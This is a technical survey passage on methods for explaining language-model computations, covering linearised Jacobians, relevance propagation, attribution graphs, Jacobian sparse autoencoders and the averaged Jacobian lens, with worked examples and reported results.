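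JuntaLearner scores sets of heads together, starting with large sets and shrinking them, so it can detect heads that matter only in combination. On average it was only about as good as exact patching of single heads. It was much faster on the largest model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on Llama's slowest task compared with 97 for exact patching, but slower on the two smaller models.

These benchmarks have also been used to test methods that change the backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, ran MIB's Llama tasks with RelP, which replaces the ordinary gradient with one from a linearised network.

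### Routes without gradients or patches

Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita proposed in 2024, need only one ordinary forward pass. The method relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If the vector $y$ at some point is the sum of terms $z_j$, each term's importance is its share of

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1\big),$$

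where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Suppose $y = (3, 1)$ is the sum of $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. The proximities are 3 and 1, so the first term receives 75% of the importance and the second 25%. The algorithm starts at the position of the prediction, keeps the terms above a threshold, and repeats the calculation at the places those terms came from until it reaches the input tokens.

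The method needs no corrupted prompt and no metric, so it can be run on any text. It can also find components that patching misses by design, such as a head that handles grammar the same way on both prompts. However, a term's importance measures how much it resembles the sum, not how much it affects the output. A large term counts in full even if the next layer erases it. Terms that cancel each other can also receive no importance. If three components write 3, −3 and 1 to a single coordinate, the first two score zero and the third receives all the importance.

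The method treats the attention weights in each head as given and splits the head's output into one term per source token. The routes therefore show which tokens a head copied information from, but they leave out the queries and keys that made it attend to those tokens.

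## Linearised networks in which the Jacobian is exact

The contributions in information flow routes add up because the method treats the attention weights as fixed. Other methods extend this idea to the whole network by fixing or replacing enough of its non-linear parts that what remains is linear and its Jacobian accounts for the output exactly. The fixed parts still affect the output, so it matters which computations each method includes in them.

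### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, uses the fact that many transformer operations have the form $A(x)\,x$, where the multiplier $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. The multiplier comes from the divisor in RMSNorm, the attention weights in attention, and the sigmoid gate $\sigma(x)$ in the Swish (or SiLU) activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$. Golden runs the model on a prompt, freezes every $A(x)$ at its value from that run, and differentiates only through the remaining $x$. The freezing affects only the gradient calculation, so the forward pass doesn't change.

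This "detached" Jacobian consists of one matrix $J_i^+$ per input token. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y$ is the final vector that the unembedding matrix turns into logits, then

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+(x)\,x_i$$

The sum needs no constant term if the model's linear layers have no biases. Its relative error was about $10^{-6}$ in single precision. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* showed that the error fell below $10^{-13}$ in double precision for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the remaining error is due to rounding. The ordinary Jacobian times the input is far from the output, partly because a normalisation layer's Jacobian times that layer's input is zero.

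A single Swish neuron, $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, shows how far this exactness extends. At $x = 2$, the gate $\sigma(x)$ is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The table compares the true output at other inputs with two predictions made from $x = 2$.

| New input | True output | Frozen gate | Ordinary derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
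| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

At $x = -2$ the real gate would fall to 0.119, but the frozen gate stays at 0.881, so the prediction is about seven times too large. The frozen slope is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. It therefore correctly predicts the effect of setting the neuron's input to zero, but understates the effect of a small change by about a fifth. In a full network, even the prediction for zeroing an input is no longer guaranteed to be correct, because removing one token changes the gates and attention weights that act on all the others.

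Exact reconstruction at one point is also a weak constraint. For any non-zero $x$ and any $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$, however the network computes $y$. A gated MLP multiplies two branches together, and either can be held constant. If the branches have the values 2 and 3, their product can be treated as a constant 2 times a variable 3, or the reverse. Golden freezes the Swish branch in Llama. Freezing the other branch and the sigmoid inside Swish would reconstruct the output equally well, but could credit different input tokens. A reconstruction error of $10^{-13}$ shows that the arithmetic is right, but isn't evidence for one split over another.

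Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian becomes very different a short distance from the input, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings from a fixed vocabulary. However, activation patching is used to study changes from one vocabulary entry to another, such as replacing "John" with "Mary".

Golden also reports experiments in which a matrix from one prompt does something useful on another. On "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge", Golden computed the detached Jacobian up to an intermediate layer. The matrices were then applied to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and the result was blended into that prompt's activation at the same layer:

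$$f(x_{\text{new}}) \;\leftarrow\; \lambda\, f(x_{\text{new}}) + (1-\lambda)\, J^+(x_{\text{steer}})\,x_{\text{new}}$$

When asked to continue "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B now wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B described the bridge as being on a hiking trail in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B described it as a Broadway show. Golden takes this as validation that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations.

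The evidence is thin, since the paper shows three pilot examples and compares them only with unsteered text. There is also a simpler explanation. Golden finds that a few singular vectors dominate these matrices, and a matrix dominated by one of them maps almost any input to nearly the same direction. Multiplying by such a matrix would be much like adding a fixed "Bridge" vector, which is how ordinary steering works. The experiments suggest that the matrix's main output direction is meaningful, but they don't test whether the matrix predicts how the model would process the new prompt.

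### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, leads to a similar construction from a different starting point. It assigns the output score to the last layer as "relevance" and passes it backwards so that every layer's shares add up to the same total. In a linear layer, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times activation. Non-linear operations would change the total, so they have their own rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists these rules for transformers, and most of them freeze the same things that Golden freezes.

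| Operation | Rule | What the scores no longer explain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant | How the vector's size sets the scale |
| GELU or SiLU | Write the output as $x$ times a factor and freeze the factor | Why the neuron is open or closed |
| Attention | Freeze the attention weights | Why the head attends where it does |
| Product of two branches | Give each branch half the relevance | Why the split should be equal |

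The attention rule is disputed. CP-LRP, one version of LRP, follows the table and sends all relevance through the value vectors. AttnLRP, another version, sends half of it through the attention weights to the queries and keys, using a first-order approximation of the softmax. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both with leave-one-out effects, measured by masking each token of a film review in turn and recording the change in the logit that a fine-tuned BERT gave its prediction. On a dataset of short texts, CP-LRP scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with these effects, and AttnLRP scores 0.22. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both the short texts and the longer reviews.

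On the short texts, ignoring the effect on attention weights therefore worked better than using a poor estimate of it. When You and colleagues froze the attention weights in only some layers, most of the improvement came from the middle and late layers. They suspect that the first-order softmax rule fails where several attention scores are large but similar, because removing one token can then matter far more than the local slope indicates.

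Leave-one-out isn't a perfect standard either. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves. On the longer reviews, the gap was 6.8 for CP-LRP and 6.4 for AttnLRP, but only 3.1 for the leave-one-out scores. A long review probably expresses the same opinion in several places, so deleting any one word changes little.

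Equal splitting also makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with $y = x_1x_2x_3$ and inputs of 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the output of 24 splits into 12 for $x_3$ and 6 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets 12 and the others 6 each. The function and its gradient are the same in both cases, and setting any one input to zero removes all 24. The same effect appeared in their two small image classifiers with softmax-free attention, which computed the same function in a different order. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these were inaccurate, and their correlation with the leave-one-out effects was −0.37.

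### Relevance coefficients in place of gradients

RelP, short for relevance patching, applies these rules to the comparison between two prompts. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the LRP coefficient, where attribution patching uses the gradient. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze normalisation divisors and activation factors, and halved the products in models with gated MLPs, but used no special rule for attention. The softmax therefore keeps its ordinary gradient, so the estimate still includes the effect on attention weights, which can introduce saturation errors.

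RelP was tested on 100 pairs of name prompts in eight models. For four of those models, the table shows the correlation of attribution patching (first) and RelP (second) with activation patching.

| Patched part | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
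| MLP outputs | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well.

Freezing the divisor probably accounts for part of the gain in the residual stream. The ordinary gradient predicted no change for the earlier patch from $(3,4)$ to $(-3,-4)$, but fixing the divisor at 5 gives the exact change, $(-6,-8)/5 = (-1.2,-1.6)$.

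These results cover one task, and a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. The correlations are also much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so it isn't clear how well the method scales.

In a second test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that express an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP produced circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, with a fraction of the computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas accounting for half took roughly 1,500 neurons.

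### Attribution graphs

Freezing a neuron's gate does not explain why the gate had that value. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses this by replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to imitate the outputs of all the model's MLPs using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, activates if its input exceeds a threshold, and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a celebrity or an instruction to name a sport.

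The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly. When it replaced them in an 18-layer test model, the model predicted the same next token as before on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, as a constant called an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. The corrected model then reproduces all the original's activations and logits on that prompt.

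An attribution graph shows the connections inside this corrected model. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\; J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell\to t}\; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector with which the target reads the residual stream. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the Jacobian of the original model with MLP outputs, attention weights and divisors held constant, so it includes only routes that run straight along the residual stream or through the value vectors of attention heads. Effects that pass through other features appear as paths of several edges.

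The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 1.2 from one feature, −0.3 from another and 0.4 from an error node. The total is 1.3, so the feature is active. The sum is exact, but nobody can trace the error node's 0.4 further back. The graph, like the detached Jacobian, is also exact only for the run that produced it. If someone removes the first source, the input falls to 0.1, the feature switches off, and its activation drops by 1.3 instead of 1.2.

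Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph showed one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to 9 would give a last digit of 8, but the researchers caution against reading much into this, since suppressing the 9 gave 91 and not 92.

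Broader tests gave mixed results. The graph's values for one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when the researchers made the same change in the corrected model and the original, the results differed one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The case studies were easier tests because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and kept the attention weights frozen during the intervention.

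Error nodes sometimes hide the cause of a model's behaviour. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though their inactivity can matter. For instance, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them.

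The largest omission is in attention. Freezing the attention weights keeps the mixing term of the attention Jacobian but sets the routing term to zero. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the text mentions "Aunt Sally", and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". An attention head selected that word because it had followed "Aunt" before, but the graph has no edge for this selection because it happens in the queries and keys.

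The gap is more serious for a multiple-choice question. Asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to features at the "B" in the question. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate analysis, Ameisen and colleagues found features that mark a correct answer, and interventions showed that these played a crucial role, presumably by drawing attention to the right option. One could attribute an attention score to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

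Researchers outside the company can build these graphs too, with the software for open-weight models described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Training features for a sparse Jacobian

Even when only a few features are active, each may depend on all the others. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the features so that their connections are sparse as well. They place one sparse autoencoder at the input of an MLP and another at its output, and look at the function that turns the input features into the output features. The training loss penalises the entries of its Jacobian $J$:

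$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert$$

The first two terms measure how well the autoencoders reconstruct the MLP's input $x$ and output $y$. Each autoencoder keeps only its $k$ largest features, with $k = 32$ in the main experiments, so at most 1,024 entries of the Jacobian are non-zero for any token. For the simple MLPs in Pythia models, Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of autoencoders took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder. In Pythia-410M, setting $\lambda$ to about 0.5 made the Jacobian far sparser with only a slight loss in reconstruction. In a smaller model, values of $\lambda$ above 1 worsened every quality measure.

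They also ran the control recommended in the dead-salmon study, comparing trained transformers with copies that had random weights. Jacobians were sparser in the trained transformers, and the penalty increased sparsity much more in them. The sparse connections therefore seem to reflect something the network learned. This is useful evidence because earlier work had found that ordinary sparse autoencoders produce features with roughly equal interpretability scores in trained and random transformers.

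This method doesn't freeze the MLP, so its Jacobian could still be inaccurate for large changes. Farnik and colleagues tested this by lowering one input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation is 2.5) and measuring the change in one output feature. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the change almost exactly. In a sample of 10,000 of these relationships between one input feature and one output feature, 88% were linear, 10% were linear above a cut-off and zero below it, and 2% had some other shape.

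The 97.7% figure is less impressive than it looks because training pushes most entries of the Jacobian towards zero, so many of the correct predictions must be of almost no change. In most of the failures, the Jacobian is near zero but the output changes a lot, typically because the feature was close to its cut-off. These failures may therefore be a sizeable share of the large effects. Varying one feature at a time also can't reveal interactions. The earlier metric $2a + ab$ is linear in $a$ and $b$ separately, yet changing both together left an error of 0.4.

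The reconstruction error contains whatever the features don't explain, and the method doesn't analyse anything outside the chosen MLP, including attention. The published version also doesn't cover the gated MLPs that most recent models use.

### Beyond first order

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) keeps the non-linear parts. A jet is a Taylor series cut off after a chosen order and treated as a function. The method expands each block around the separate vectors that make up the residual stream, combines the expansions with weights that sum to 1, and records whatever is missing as an explicit remainder. A network with two blocks splits into four input-to-output paths plus the remainder, much like the expansion of $(I + A_2)(I + A_1)$. The logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate residual stream, is a special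 case at order zero.

A higher-order expansion doesn't necessarily have a smaller remainder, because Taylor's theorem guarantees accuracy only near the point of expansion, and one component of the residual stream can be far from the full sum. The match can still be close. On one sentence in GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logits from a first-order expansion had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the model's and gave the same top token at every position. But the researchers had adjusted the weights by gradient descent to fit the model's output, which accounts for some of the agreement.

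Chen and colleagues prove that networks whose only non-linearity is ReLU have an exact first-order expansion, but the exactness depends on how the expansions are weighted. For $\text{ReLU}(3 + x_2)$ with $x_2 = -1$, expanding around 3 gives the correct value of 2 and expanding around −1 gives 0, so the first expansion must get all the weight. With $x_2 = -5$, the first expansion gives −2 and the second gives the correct value of 0, so the second must get all the weight. Choosing the right weights requires knowing whether the sum is positive, which is the condition the ReLU itself tests.

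## Jacobians averaged over many texts: the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses a matrix averaged over many texts. This matrix describes what an activation tends to make the model output across contexts, though it isn't exact for any one text. A linearised network, by contrast, reproduces a single run exactly, but its matrix can be badly wrong for a different prompt.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's usual effect on the output with effects that depend on how that prompt uses the concept. Suppose the residual stream has a direction for "basketball". A push along it raises the logit of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", but might lower it after "The one sport he never played was". Averaging over enough texts should cancel the prompt-specific effects and leave the common one.

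Hernandez and colleagues had already averaged Jacobians in this way, for one relation at a time. For the relation "plays the instrument", they differentiated the model's representation of the answer with respect to its representation of the subject and averaged over a few examples. The resulting linear map takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same principle to the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to choose a relation first.

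### The matrix, the readout and the J-space

For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues compute

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right)\quad\text{over all texts and all pairs } t \le t'$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The average runs over source positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining data. Each backward pass starts from one coordinate of layer $L$ at all positions, so it returns the effect summed over $t'$. At a width of 4,096, a thousand texts take about 4.1 million passes, but researchers do this only once per model.

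To read an activation, they replace all the later layers with this one matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token has a direction in the residual stream, called its J-lens vector, which is the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. A token's score before the softmax is the dot product of the activation with this vector, up to a scale factor from the normalisation.

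A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so there are many ways to write any activation as a combination of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of combinations that use only a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. For example, if the J-lens vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and only one can be used at a time, the J-space consists of three rays. The J-space component of the activation $(2, 0.1)$ is the nearest point on these rays, $(2,0)$, and the remainder is $(0, 0.1)$. In Claude models, the remainder is much larger than the J-space component, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations.

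### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. It assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is a fair approximation near the output but a poor one earlier. The tuned lens learns a correction for the change of coordinates between layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, fit a matrix and a constant vector for each layer of a frozen model, and found the result more predictive and reliable than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters. According to the documentation of their software, *Tuned Lens*, training minimises the KL divergence from the model's final output.

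Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on a prompt that requires identifying Mars and then its colour. They give depths in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as percentages.

| Lens | Map applied to the activation | Top readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | "Mars", then "red"; word fragments below 58% depth |
| Tuned lens | Trained to match the output | "red" from 38% depth onwards |
| Jacobian lens | Average Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

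The comparison was repeated on six sets of prompts, each of which requires an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On all six, the Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and for passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and large for the other four, which included multilingual prompts and order of operations in arithmetic. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts on two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On two-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

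The order reverses when the lenses are compared on how well they predict the model's next token. On that test, the tuned lens is best at every depth and the Jacobian lens is worst through most of the network. In the first third of the layers, however, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from its constant vector, so it mostly predicts common tokens regardless of the input.

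Replications have been mixed. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked for a public review, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that a small team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 texts. *J-Lens* (2026), a post about a failed replication, reports that in GPT-2 the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, both with 30 texts and with 150. One measure was the rank of the correct answer, on which a lens that avoids predicting the output should do badly. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on a task where it should have done better. GPT-2 may be too small to have much of the structure that the lens detects, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open how that structure depends on model size.

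### Why regression skips ahead

According to Nanda's review, the tuned lens uses regression to find the final state that usually accompanies thoughts of, say, basketball, including everything that later layers usually compute from them. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative to measure the effect of adding an infinitesimal amount of "basketball". Such a small change doesn't switch any later neurons on or off, so it mostly passes through to the output without triggering further associations.

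A small example shows both the argument and its limits. Let $h$ be 1 in the half of texts that are about basketball and 0 in the rest. The final layer contains $h$ and a second value for "stadium", which a later neuron computes as $\sigma(20(h-0.5))$. The regression slopes are 1 for "basketball" and 1.00 for "stadium". The average derivatives are 1 and 0.0009, because the neuron is nearly flat at both 0 and 1. Regression therefore detects both concepts, while the Jacobian detects only "basketball", which is already present.

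The result depends on $h$ being a switch. If $h$ followed a normal distribution around 0.5, many of its values would fall where the neuron is steep, and the two methods would agree exactly. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, base their account of the lens on this case. For normally distributed activations, a theorem by Charles Stein gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

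The right-hand side is the slope of the best least-squares fit. Yan and colleagues conclude that the lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's average future state. They split the error into a part due to curvature and a part due to activations that aren't normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, both parts were smaller in layers closer to the output, which is consistent with the poor readouts in early layers.

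Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The theorem also treats the final state as a function of one activation alone, but in a transformer it depends on the other positions too. A regression coefficient includes any effect of those positions that correlates with the activation, while a Jacobian holds them fixed. If the theorem applied closely, the Jacobian lens would be hard to distinguish from a regression on future states, and Nanda's explanation would be much weaker.

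### Choices within the average

Gurnee and colleagues varied how the lens is computed on Sonnet 4.5 and found fairly consistent results. By default, they stop at the next-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens. Taking the mean of the Jacobians worked slightly better than taking the median for finding intermediate concepts. The lens outperformed both alternatives with as few as 10 texts and improved modestly with more.

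They also froze the attention weights, which removes the routing term from every Jacobian. This could even increase the effect of ablating the lens's directions. A plausible explanation is that routing matters a great deal for individual prompts, but its effects vary so much between texts that they cancel out in the average.

The range of later positions seems to matter more. In a review, Nanda interprets the same tests as showing that versions restricted to the current position only mildly outperform the logit lens. After "Michael Jordan", the word "basketball" is unlikely to come next but quite likely to come soon, so a lens that counts later tokens is more likely to detect it.

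### Which directions survive averaging

An average of matrices need not resemble any of them. Suppose the Jacobians in two contexts are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{with average}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second direction has three times the effect of the first in each context, but it vanishes from the average because its effect changes sign between contexts. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of averaged Jacobians differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians.

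They then work out what an average favours. Let $K$ be the Jacobian for one context and one distance between source and target, $G_c$ the average over distances within context $c$, and $J$ the average over everything. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they define

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}\lVert Kv\rVert,\qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert Kv\rVert},\qquad \rho_c(v)=\frac{\lVert Jv\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}$$

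The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later token and falls towards 0 if it keeps changing. The context coherence $\rho_c$ does the same for different texts. Multiplying the three leaves $\lVert Jv\rVert$, so the leading singular value of the lens is

$$\sigma_1(J) = \max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\;\rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

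In the example above, the second direction has a magnitude of 3 and a context coherence of 0, so its product is 0. The first direction ranks higher because its product is 1.

This formula is an identity, so experiments can't refute it, but they can test whether all three factors matter in real models. Ostrow and colleagues measured the factors at one intermediate layer of each model, on text they had not used to fit the lens. In all four models, all three factors fell steadily from the lens's first directions to its last. Principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, showed no such order, although in Qwen3-14B their magnitudes matched the lens's after the fifth direction.

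None of the three factors measures how much the activations vary. If later layers pass on only the first of two coordinates, the lens selects that coordinate whether it accounts for 1% or 99% of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that a selected direction can explain any share of the variance. The theory therefore allows the J-space's share of under 10% but doesn't predict it.

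The formula concerns singular directions, while the lens's readouts use token vectors. Each token's vector is a weighted sum of the singular directions, where a direction's weight depends on its singular value and on how well its effect matches the token's unembedding vector. The J-space also uses a sparse decomposition, which the theory doesn't analyse.

### A test with known hidden states

Ostrow and colleagues also built a task where the right answer is known in advance. Three hidden states each move around a ring, and each token reveals either all of them or none. A model that predicts the next token must keep track of the states between reveals. The best possible predictor, a Bayes filter, has a simple formula, so the researchers could calculate its Jacobian lens by hand and predict how the lens of a trained transformer would rank the states.

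The first experiment varied persistence, the probability $\lambda$ that a state carries on instead of jumping to a random place. For states that otherwise stay put, the magnitude is

$$a = \frac{\lambda r}{1-r},\qquad r=\lambda(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a reveal. If half the tokens reveal the states, raising $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.95 raises $a$ from 0.53 to 0.86. Two-layer transformers trained on the task had lens directions in the predicted order in every run.

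In the second experiment, the states moved at different speeds. If a state jumps halfway round its ring at each token, its effect changes sign each time, so averaging over later tokens cancels the effect. The order again matched in every run at the first layer and in all but one run at the second.

In the third, a separate key determined whether a token showed a state or its opposite, so the token's effect depended on context. The order was right, but the measurements were noisier. One state's context coherence should have been 0 but was much higher in the transformers, perhaps because they had learned a way of handling the key that varies less with context.

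The theory also predicts the persistence at which two states swap places in the ranking. The prediction was exact for the Bayes filter and off by up to about 0.07 for the transformers. The transformers were very small, but the test shows that the lens's ranking can follow from the statistics of a task.

### Short horizons and a few influential positions

Averaging hides which pairs of source and target positions contribute most. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs carried most of the total. Some large values occurred where the source and target were the same position, so they mainly concerned the next token. Others formed stripes, where one position influenced many later ones or was influenced by many earlier ones. They therefore describe the lens's readouts as a mixture of short-range predictions and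 a few widely shared concepts.

They tested this by building lenses from selected pairs, each fitted on the same 200 texts. One measure counts the layer and position combinations where the intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens, averaged over six tasks.

| Pairs of positions used | Concept in top ten | Final layers in a row that predict the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
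| Largest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Keeping the largest 20% raised the count most on multilingual prompts, from 40.1 to 48.4, and lowered it slightly on two-step facts. Short-range pairs alone still found most of the concepts, so the last two rows don't support a clean split. This fits poorly with Nanda's reading that later positions account for most of the lens's advantage, though the models and measures differ. The count also rises when a concept stays visible across many neighbouring layers, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the lens found more concepts.

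### What the lens must miss

A concept without a single-token name has no J-lens vector, so "prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. Which concepts are missing depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's review reports that these appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences. An English vocabulary might have no token for a similar internal state. The readout also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of which belongs to which.

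Averaging can also make the lens miss some directions. If a direction's effect depends on context, for instance because an earlier sentence reverses a rule, it tends to cancel out in the average. The same tends to happen if the effect changes from word to word, as Ostrow and colleagues expect for grammatical information. They propose a family of lenses that weight later tokens by an oscillating factor instead of equally, and these lenses picked out the faster-changing states in their toy task.

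An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a model can use information that doesn't appear in the readout. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared among the readout's top tokens. When the model was asked instead to name the part of speech, the same passage produced related readouts at three positions.

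The lens can also miss concepts because it relies on derivatives. In the basketball example, the near-zero slope usefully kept "stadium" out of the readout. But if that neuron were the only route by which the concept affected the output, the lens wouldn't show the concept even though it determined the answer. This is the same saturation error as before, and averaging doesn't remove it when almost every text falls on a flat part of the curve.

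In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) removed the 768 of 2,304 directions that the average Jacobian transmits most weakly from Gemma-2-2B's activations at one layer. If 0% is the model's loss with the whole activation set to zero and 100% is its normal loss, the model scored 95% after the removal at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. Simple classifiers limited to a few coordinates did better on one benchmark without these directions. Noroozi and colleagues caution that a direction with a small average effect may still matter in particular contexts or at intermediate layers.

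### Repairs for noisy readouts

In roughly the first third of a model, the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian is too poor to find it. *R-Lens* (2026) tests the second possibility by computing the same average with RelP's relevance rules for normalisation and MLPs, leaving attention unchanged. The resulting matrix is not an average derivative, so it doesn't estimate the effect of a small change.

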